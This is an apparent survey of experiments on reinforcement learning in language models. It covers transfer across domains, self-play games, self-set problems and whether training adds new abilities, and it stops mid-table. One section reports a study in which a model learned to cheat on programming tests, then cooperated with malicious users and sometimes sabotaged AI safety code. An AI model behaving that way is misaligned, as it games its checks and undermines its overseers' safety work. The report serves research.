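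Training on only 1,000 chat questions raised the MATH500 score to 76.4%, which was more than half of the total improvement. Such a quick gain looks more like bringing out an existing ability than teaching a new one, and other researchers have raised Qwen models' mathematics scores even with random rewards. On the hardest problems, those from AIME, the model still scored slightly higher after mathematics training (14.3%) than after chat training (11.7%).

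Most of the apparent transfer from mathematics to conversation may have come from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, a quarter of the base model's replies reached the length limit, and after mathematics training only 3% did. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already hold a conversation. Mathematics training raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0% to 27.2%, whereas chat training raised it to 45.9%.

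The conversation tests somewhat favour the reward model, because both it and the judge estimate which answer people would prefer. When the researchers replaced the judge with a different model, chat training's lead over mathematics training on AlpacaEval shrank from 31 points to 13. Chat training also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

These results both support and weaken the argument by precedent. Training with exact rewards for mathematics left conversational ability mostly unchanged in a model that could already converse, as one would expect from the argument. But developers are not limited to exact rewards. A model trained on half mathematics and half chat questions, with the same reward model for both, scored 78.6% on MATH500 and 76.6% on Arena-Hard, close to the best results on each.

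### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Experiments with agents come closer to the game systems, because an agent takes a series of actions and sees the result of each one. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five text environments. The agent shops online in WebShop, answers questions with a search engine in SearchQA, crafts Minecraft items in TextCraft, does household chores in ALFWorld and moves around a grid in BabyAI. The researchers trained chat versions of Qwen2.5 with GRPO in one environment at a time and rewarded them for completing tasks.

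The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. Scores rose in 15 of the 20 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment. Skill carried over much better within one environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the model's score on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%.

Training on SearchQA raised the model's score in WebShop from 28.6% to 47.1%, apparently because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on that list.

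A similar study at Meta found losses instead of small gains. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate examples from three of their four environments, because it otherwise almost never succeeded in one of them. They then trained it with GRPO in one environment at a time. The model gained an average of 36 points in the environment where it trained, but its score fell in all 12 tests in other environments, by about 4 points on average.

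Both studies included WebShop and ALFWorld. Qwen's score on WebShop's shopping tasks rose by 5.7 points after training on ALFWorld's household chores, while Llama's fell by 7.8. The studies used different base models and prepared them differently, so the comparison can't identify the cause. It does show that one model's result may not predict even whether another model's score will rise or fall.

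Liu and colleagues found two ways to reduce the losses. The first was to add irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall. The model completed 21.9% of the household tasks before training in WebShop, 17.0% after ordinary training, and 25.8% after training with the added details. The agent presumably had to learn to pick out what mattered, much as varied levels stopped CoinRun agents from memorising. The second was to let the model write out its reasoning during training, which helped preserve its performance in other environments even when the reasoning did not improve performance in the trained one. This fits Yao's claim that reasoning lets an agent apply general knowledge to a new task.

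Training in several environments also caused less conflict than the Atari results might suggest. A model that Xi and colleagues trained in all five environments one after another did about as well as one trained on a random mixture of them. But adding an environment could reduce transfer. Training a model in BabyAI after TextCraft lowered its score in WebShop, which it had not trained in, from 38.3% to 23.0%.

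*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports stronger transfer in a larger, 35-billion-parameter model that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. Reinforcement learning on a computer terminal, where the agent types commands, raised the model's terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose by 11.5 points in software engineering, 11.8 in web search and 5.0 in the use of other software tools.

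These gains appeared within the first ten training steps. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes them to general knowledge of how environments respond and how errors spread. But the model had no earlier training in this kind of prediction, so it may only have learned what a good prediction looks like. The experiment also does not show that the model became a better agent, because predicting the result of a command differs from choosing the right command.

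### When a habit spreads

Reinforcement learning can also change how a model behaves outside the trained domain. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks prevented most of the other misbehavior, even though the model still cheated.

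This is a spread of behaviour, which is weak evidence that skill spreads too. A pretrained model can already write deceptive text, so training only has to make it do so more often. To draft a good contract, a model needs to know what the contract should contain, and cheating on programming tests doesn't teach that. The distinction is less clear for useful habits. If mathematics training makes a model check its work, this habit could raise its score in law without teaching it any law. That gain would be valuable, but the model's existing legal knowledge would limit it.

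### What small open models can show

The table gives the main results, with gains in percentage points. Where a study trained several models, the figures are for the one named.

| Study | Starting model | Training and reward | Gain where trained | Gain elsewhere | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | One of six domains; right or wrong | 3.7 to 25.4 | 1.5 to 10.6 on average | Small tests, also used to choose the best version |
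| Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | Mathematics only; match with a reference answer | 14.4 | 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, 3.1 on SuperGPQA | Gains include learning to answer properly |
| Hu and colleagues, released models | 18 pairs of models | Various | 2.9 | −3.2 | Data and methods differ; some answers probably unreadable |
| Hu and colleagues, experiment | 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers | Mathematics; exact check | 3.1 | −1.8 | Little left to gain |
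| Yin and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-4B base | Mathematics; exact check | 8.2 on MATH500 | 37.7 on Arena-Hard | Base model often failed to finish answers |
| Yin and colleagues, chat | Qwen3-4B base | Chat; reward model | 52.9 on Arena-Hard | 7.6 on MATH500 | Reward and judge use similar standards |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B chat model | One of five environments; task success | 41.5 | 3.4 | Simple text environments |
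| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B chat model after imitation | One of four environments; task success | 36 | −4 | Few environments |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | Predicting terminal responses | 14.2 | 5.0 to 11.8 | Tests prediction, not action |

These experiments on small open models show that training with a narrow reward can also improve performance on other tasks, and that the reward, the training questions and the starting model all affect how far the improvement extends. They provide much less evidence about how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

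The training runs were short. Each copy in Yin and colleagues' experiment wrote about 61,000 answers, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million. Longer training could strengthen general habits such as checking, or make a model more specialised. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between mathematics and other domains widened during training and then levelled off, but their run used one set of problems in one domain.

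The effect of model size is also uncertain. A larger base model has more knowledge for training to bring out, which should help transfer. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models transfer no better, but they compared only a few model families, and in the programming family the larger version transferred far better than the smaller one. Most of the experiments also used Qwen models, and the results from Llama often differed.

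Frontier developers train on many domains at once, so transfer from a single domain matters less to them than transfer from a broad mix of domains to work outside it. The tests in these experiments also consist mostly of short answers, brief conversations and simple simulated tasks, and none resembles negotiating a lease over several weeks. A frontier developer could measure transfer from a broad mix more directly by leaving one kind of work, such as legal drafting, out of a full training run and comparing the model's drafting before and after the run.

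## Experiments that train language models through games and self-play

It is unclear from AlphaZero's results whether its skill was limited to one game because its reward was narrow or because it was trained from scratch. Researchers have since trained language models in much the same way, by having them play against themselves and learn from winning and losing, but these models start with what they have learned from text. If the narrow reward limits skill, they should improve at the game and at little else. These experiments are therefore the closest test of the argument by precedent. The agents that DeepMind trained from scratch on many games are a less direct test because they had no outside knowledge to draw on.

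### Learning from three small games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three text-based games for two players. The first is noughts and crosses. The second is Kuhn Poker, in which each player holds one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and can bet, call or fold. The third is Simple Negotiation, in which the players trade goods such as wood and gold without knowing what the goods are worth to each other. All three games are *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

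A single model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. It receives +1, 0 or −1 when the game ends. Some seats are better than others, so the training subtracts the average result for that seat:

$$A = R - b_{G,p}.$$

R is the result, and b is the running average for player p in game G. If the first player at noughts and crosses has been averaging 0.3, a win from that seat has an advantage of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a loss has an advantage of −1 − 0.3 = −1.3. When the researchers left out these separate averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. This fits Yao's account of why written reasoning matters.

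Each run lasted 400 steps, with 128 samples per step. The researchers then gave the models eight reasoning tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores on the eight tests.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
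|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation for every model, and it raised mathematics scores without using any mathematics problems. But the gain was only 2.0 points for Llama, which could already follow instructions, and 1.4 for the DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason by imitating R1. Training the smaller Qwen model on Kuhn Poker alone produced about nine-tenths of its total gain, bringing its score to 43.4. A model can't learn much mathematics from a three-card game, so the training probably changed how it used what it had already learned.

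The opponent also mattered. A copy of the model trained against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores rose less than with self-play and then levelled off. Training against random moves did not improve reasoning. So the gains depended on the game being a real contest, not just on receiving a reward.

#### Unseen games

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on seven games that were not part of their training. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the smaller Qwen model's win rate rose from 7.8% to 31.6% at Snake, from 0.2% to 99.8% at the dice game Pig, and from 49.6% to 84.0% at Truth and Deception.

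These gains are less impressive when compared with the ordinary chat version of the model, which won 25.2%, 97.6% and 75.5% of the same games without this training. At noughts and crosses, the base model had won only 17.5% of its games, while a program that picked moves at random won 24.5%. The base model was probably making illegal moves or writing moves that the game could not read. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to make valid moves.

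#### Following habits from games to mathematics

To see what might have carried over, the researchers used GPT-4.1 to search 290 records of play and 46,792 mathematics solutions for three reasoning methods. Late in training, the model being trained worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It looked for patterns in 35% of games and 45% of solutions. It calculated expected values (the average of a choice's possible results, weighted by probability) in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

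These figures measure how common each habit is in each setting, but Liu and colleagues read them as rates of transfer, with case-by-case analysis carrying over almost fully and expected values much less. Checking cases is a standard technique in competition mathematics, and many problems don't call for an expected value. The match between 72% and 71% is consistent with transfer, but it doesn't show that the habit of checking cases came from the games.

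### Tricks that work in only one game

A win reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. One poker player might fold because a bet usually means a strong card, while another lists the possible cards and compares the expected results. If both do well, both habits become stronger, though only listing cases helps in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *STRATAGEM* that self-play therefore teaches game-specific tricks along with reusable reasoning.

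Their remedy brings in GPT-4 as a judge. It scores how abstract and reusable the reasoning is, φ, from 0 to 1, and how well the reasoning deepens, adapts and holds together over the game, ψ, from −1 to 1. The advantage becomes

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi.$$

Suppose a win has an advantage of 0.8. If φ is 1 and ψ is 0.75, the advantage rises to 0.95. If the player relied entirely on poker-specific knowledge, φ and ψ are both 0, and the model learns nothing from the win. φ also multiplies losses, so a player who calculates carefully but loses to an unlucky card gets the full penalty, while one who loses by following a rule of thumb gets almost none. φ therefore makes the model learn mainly from games with abstract reasoning, but only ψ directly rewards a quality of that reasoning.

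Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games and tested it on mathematics, general reasoning and programming. Across the nine tests, the base model averaged 36.9, their own re-run of SPIRAL 41.9, and STRATAGEM 47.2, or 44.9 without ψ. Some of the most striking gains come from very few questions. The score on the 2024 AIME doubled from 10% to 20%, which is three more right answers out of 30.

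The re-run also casts doubt on the size of SPIRAL's original result. On the eight tests that both papers used, SPIRAL gained 4.4 points in the re-run, compared with 10.5 in the original paper. The re-run found no gain on the 2024 AIME and a five-point loss on the AMC competition.

The criticism about tricks seems only partly right. Human raters who did not know which model had produced the reasoning scored its abstraction at 2.48 out of 5 before training, 3.24 after SPIRAL and 4.06 after STRATAGEM, so SPIRAL's ordinary self-play had already made the reasoning more abstract. STRATAGEM is a less pure test of the effect of games than SPIRAL, because GPT-4's standards of good reasoning shape its training. Those standards might have helped just as much if the model had trained on ordinary word problems.

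### Generating the games

Agents in CoinRun needed thousands of levels before they could play new ones well, so language models might also benefit from training on many more than three games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to create new games. One model designs the rules, and another writes the code that decides which moves are legal and who has won. A fixed template handles the scoring and the hidden information, so the generated code cannot corrupt them. A third model, from a different family, then programs the same rules independently, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results.

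This produced 26 new games. Changes such as a larger board, different symbols or a ban on opening in the centre expanded the collection to 336 variants.

The model first imitated Qwen3-32B playing the games against itself, then improved through its own self-play. Other copies of the model imitated Qwen3-32B on SPIRAL's three games or on non-game problems, including logic puzzles and competition mathematics. All the imitation runs in the table used the same amount of text. Scores are averages over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects.

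| Starting model | Before | Imitation, no games | Imitation, SPIRAL's games | Imitation, generated games | Generated games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating a larger model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitation added 17.0 points and self-play added 2.4. Imitating the larger model on non-game problems worked nearly as well as imitating it on games for three of the models, and better for Mistral, so the choice of material mattered much less than having a larger model to imitate. The generated games still have a practical advantage, because nobody has to supply the answers.

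Another copy was trained to imitate the teacher's moves without its reasoning, and its average fell to 28.8. This shows that the benefit comes from the reasoning text, though it doesn't fully rule out a gain from learning to answer in the right format, because this copy also learned to answer without reasoning first.

Increasing the number of game families from four to 23 raised the average score from 59.1 to 63.5, with the number of recorded games held constant. Adding recordings of the same families stopped helping after about 1,000. Imitation raised logic scores by 28.5 points, mathematics by 13.2 and knowledge by 6.7. Logic puzzles resemble the decisions players make in these games, so this looks like the usual pattern in which transfer is strongest to similar tasks.

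### Models that set their own problems

In *proposer-solver self-play*, a model acts as both a proposer, which sets problems, and a solver, which answers them. The proposer earns a reward for problems of suitable difficulty, so it keeps the challenge matched to the solver's ability, as an equal opponent does in chess. Three methods of this kind differ mainly in how they decide which answer is right.

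In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the proposer writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. The solver then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Running the code gives an exact answer, as the rules do in a board game.

R-Zero poses reasoning questions in ordinary language, so it cannot check answers by running code. Instead, it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that the question-writer and the solver both develop from a single base model without any human-provided tasks.

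In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer receives a document from a collection of 20,000 and writes a question whose answer is in the document. The solver has to answer without seeing the document. Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to ask for the Moon's diameter. Later, it used the same passage to ask how far an alien planet must be from its star for the planet's moon to cover the star exactly in an eclipse.

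The methods also define a good problem differently. If the solver gets a problem right once in eight tries, Absolute Zero's proposer earns 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. SPICE's reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p)-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right),$$

where p is the share of right answers. It is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and about 0.37 at one in eight. When Liu and colleagues put Absolute Zero's reward into SPICE, its average score was 40.7 instead of 44.9. But Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, found that aiming for a 50% success rate in Absolute Zero slightly lowered its accuracy. The best difficulty target evidently depends on the rest of the system.

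SPICE also compares all three methods on four base models, using 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning. R-Zero gained 3.3 to 9.4 points, Absolute Zero 3.5 to 8.9, and SPICE 5.7 to 11.9. Models trained with Absolute Zero improved at mathematics even though they practised only on code. In a separate comparison, SPICE scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so the outside information accounted for part of its lead.

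### Whether the gains continue

AlphaGo Zero kept improving over 40 days and 29 million games. Language models that set their own problems have often stopped improving much sooner. According to Liu and colleagues, one such system, R-Zero, gets worse after three or four rounds, while the accuracy of the answers it treats as correct falls from 79% to 63%. The solver is then trained on more wrong answers as if they were right.

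*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) traces the early plateau to a difference between games and language. Chess has fixed rules that constrain both players, but no outside rule determines whether a question makes sense or is hard, so the proposer can settle into a narrow range of questions that still earn rewards. Keeping the questions varied raised the solver's score by an average of 4.4 points in an 8-billion-parameter model.

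An exact checker helps only if it also controls which problems enter training. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested this on a solver that had to predict the output of programs. When the researchers stopped checking which problems entered training, performance collapsed irreversibly, whichever reward they used. The same happened in an artificial language with 15 operations, so quirks of ordinary code did not cause the collapse.

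Even when its problems are valid, the proposer can exploit its reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that over long runs the proposer learns to write artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing. To prevent this, the model takes on a third role, judging whether each problem is natural and relevant to a theorem it has not yet proved. After 200 rounds in Lean, the language for machine-checked proofs that AlphaProof used, a model with 7 billion parameters had solved more problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters solved with four attempts per problem. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model's run included 6.3 million attempts. Still, the result shows that self-play can keep producing gains for much longer with both a checker and a guard against useless problems.

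A more encouraging result without Lean comes from *MM-Zero* (2026), in which models that answer questions about images were still improving in the fifth round of self-play. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the improvement would last.

### How the gains compare with training on mathematics

Several of the studies used Qwen3-4B-Base and the competition problems in MATH500, as did Yin and colleagues in their experiments on mathematics and chat. The table lists their results together.

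| Training | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, exact check (Yin and colleagues) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 8.2 |
| Chat requests, reward model (Yin and colleagues) | 71.6 | 79.2 | 7.6 |
| Three games (SPIRAL) | 73.4 | 78.2 | 4.8 |
| Three games, SPIRAL re-run (Feng and colleagues) | 65.8 | 71.0 | 5.2 |
| Three games with GPT-4 as judge (STRATAGEM) | 65.8 | 76.0 | 10.2 |
| Self-set questions, R-Zero re-run (SPICE) | 68.2 | 72.6 | 4.4 |
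| Self-set programs, Absolute Zero re-run (SPICE) | 68.2 | 76.2 | 8.0 |
| Self-set questions from documents (SPICE) | 68.2 | 78.0 | 9.8 |

SPIRAL's gain is about three-fifths of the gain from direct training on mathematics. The methods with larger gains in the table started from lower scores, and none reached a higher final score than mathematics training. The same untrained model scored from 65.8 to 73.4, presumably because the researchers prompted it and graded its answers differently. This 7.6-point range is about as large as the average gain in the table, so small differences between the methods mean little.

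On harder problems, training on games falls much further behind. SPIRAL raised Qwen3-8B-Base from 12.1% to 26.2% on the 2024 AIME. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of similar size that had imitated R1's reasoning, scored 53.0% before game training and 54.1% afterwards. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning raised the far larger R1-Zero from 15.6% to 77.9%. These models differ in their starting points and in how much training they received, so the gaps between their scores don't measure the effect of games alone. But none of these results suggests that playing small games can replace extensive practice at mathematics.

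### New skills or existing ones

The table also supports a rival explanation, that games merely draw out skills the base model already had. Training on mathematics problems, chat requests, card games and questions about documents each raised the same model's score to between 76% and 80% in at least one experiment. These tasks are unlikely to have all taught the same mathematics. A simpler explanation is that they shared an effect, such as making the model reason for longer or finish its answers properly. This would also explain why Llama and the DeepSeek model, which had already received such training, gained so little from SPIRAL.

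A game more directly linked to mathematics had a similarly small effect on a tuned model. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model defend its solutions against critics, some of which pointed out real errors while others invented them. Two rounds raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 49.4% to 51.7% on MATH500.

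Chae and colleagues tested the explanation for Absolute Zero using pass@k on programming and mathematics problems. The trained model did better with few attempts, but with many attempts the base model caught up and slightly overtook it, though the final difference was not statistically significant. Self-play had therefore made good answers more frequent without clearly extending the set of problems the model could solve.

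They also give the theoretical reason that training cannot reinforce a solution the base model would never write. In practice, a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the limit depends on how many attempts the developer can run. Their experiments covered one method and two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The proposer set harder problems as training went on, but the model's choices also became less random, which leaves fewer unusual solutions to discover.

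The studies ran different controls, and each main comparison leaves out something that would help decide between new skills and existing ones.

| Study | Controls | Not in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRAL | Imitation of games; fixed and random opponents; single games | Equal reinforcement learning on mathematics; training only to answer in the right form |
| STRATAGEM | SPIRAL re-run; removal of ψ; single games | GPT-4's scores applied to problems that are not games |
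| GameSmith | Imitation without games; imitation without reasoning; SPIRAL's games | Self-play without imitation first; reinforcement learning on mathematics after the same imitation |
| SPICE | R-Zero; Absolute Zero; a larger fixed proposer; no documents | Training on problems written by people |
| Chae and colleagues | Base model at many attempts; fixed proposer; different proposer reward | Other self-play methods; larger models |

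A better test would start with a model that already answers in the right form and reasons at length. Researchers would train one copy on games and another on mathematics, with the same number of attempts, and compare both with the starting model on pass@1 and on pass@k for large k. SPIRAL's run on the DeepSeek model, which gained 1.4 points, comes closest to the games half of this test.

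## Experiments on whether training adds new abilities

AlphaZero started from random play, so all of its skill came from training. A language model, however, may already solve a problem occasionally before reinforcement learning. Researchers call training that only makes such successes more frequent *sharpening*. If reinforcement learning only sharpens, pretraining sets the limits of a reasoning model's abilities.

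### Counting solutions over many attempts

To tell sharpening from new ability, researchers compare the base model and the trained model on pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. A model that solves a problem with probability p has a chance of

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

of solving it at least once in k attempts, and pass@k averages this chance over all the problems in a test.

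Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each 10% of the time. After training, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 4 | 34% | 50% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt. With seven or more, the base model does better, because the trained model no longer solves one of the two problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that occasional solutions matter in practice when a system can make many attempts and use a checker to find the right one.

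Researchers don't know p, so they collect n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random group of k attempts would include at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one attempt in ten is correct, half of all possible groups of five include it, so pass@5 is 50%.

### Base models that overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They allowed up to 128 attempts per problem on some tests and up to 1,024 on the 2024 AIME and the 2023 AMC.

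The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had not, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

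Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

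Most of the improvement on other problems came in the first 150 steps, which barely reduced pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. The decline does not seem inevitable, since three of the six training algorithms the researchers compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on these problems.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' successes that came only after many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous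 case. Programming results were similar, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

The researchers suggest that the prior both helps and limits the model, because nearly every attempt stays close to what the base model would write and training rarely finds a different approach. By contrast, a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did better than its base model however many attempts each was allowed, presumably because R1's solutions contained methods that the smaller model lacked.

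These results are good evidence that ordinary training on problems a model can sometimes solve mostly makes its existing abilities more reliable. They are weaker evidence about long training, since the researchers' run had 450 steps and R1-Zero's had 10,400.

### Gains from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities, it might not need an accurate reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

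| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer written inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The researchers traced part of this to the model's habit of writing Python code as it reasoned, although it could not run the code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those answers were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with false or random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to about 90% or more. More frequent use of code cannot fully explain the gain, because using code every time at the same accuracy would have raised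 the score only to 60.9%, and training with coin-toss rewards raised it to 70.8%.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the clip in GRPO, which limits how far changing a token's probability can improve the training objective. With a limit of 20%, raising a token's probability from 0.01 improves the objective only up to 0.012, and lowering it only down to 0.008. For a token at 0.90, the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.72 has any effect. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, so on balance the clip shifts probability towards what the model already tends to write.

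Memorised answers are another possible cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to test questions in the model's pretraining data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that false rewards activate memorised shortcuts. On the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the models' pretraining data were collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training problems from outside Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources and found that random rewards mainly changed how varied the model's choices were. Clipping and memorisation could both contribute.

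Training with false or random rewards almost never improved Llama and OLMo, two other model families. A gain in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the training task, unless it gains much less when trained with random rewards. This weakens many of the experiments on transfer and self-play, which relied mainly on Qwen. Yue and colleagues' main finding is less affected by this problem because it also held for Llama.

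### What a falling pass@k can hide

In *ProRL* (short for prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Yue's. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe cite the paper in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) as evidence that longer training can make a model solve problems that its base model failed even after extensive sampling. However, Yue and colleagues found that pass@256 fell as training went on.

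A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@k score falls, because pass@k is an average across problems. For example, the score falls if the model learns to solve five problems but stops solving ten others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, looked for newly solved problems in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others.

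They attribute the losses to training on problems the model can already sometimes solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. Between the fifth and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

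Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt fails, so they used a reward that penalises each wrong answer. This makes the failed approaches less likely and others more likely. On the harder tests, the trained model's pass@256 rose above the base model's.

The evidence for new ability is modest. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so it may already have been able to find some of the "new" solutions. The full method, which concentrates training on unsolved problems, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On two larger tests, it changed the score by 0.2 points or less. The experiment shows more clearly that developers can prevent the losses, though pass@1 is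 somewhat lower as a result. It also used only Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that improved so much with random rewards.

### Building new solutions from known steps

Sharpening skills a model already has can make new solutions possible. Suppose a proof needs 40 steps, and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 1.6 million attempts, which is too rarely to find by sampling in practice. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed about 13% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes previously unsolvable problems solvable in this way.

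A model may also have to learn how to combine steps. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented functions that change strings of letters, so the model could not have seen the answers in pretraining. For example, f might reverse a string and g repeat its last letter. Applying f and then g turns "cat" into "tac" and then "tacc".

Yuan and colleagues first taught a model individual functions through ordinary text prediction, then used reinforcement learning on combinations of two. The model learned to apply combinations it had not seen, including combinations of more than two. Text prediction on the same data did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model good at those functions but not at combining them. They argue that earlier studies found no new ability because they tested tasks that the base model could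 already solve given enough attempts.

*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar failure in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills improved those skills, but training on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots did not help with problems that required both. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases.

*Composition-RL* (2026) found that training on linked pairs of problems, where the answer to one becomes part of the next, works better than training on single problems. The test used chains of three problems.

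| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
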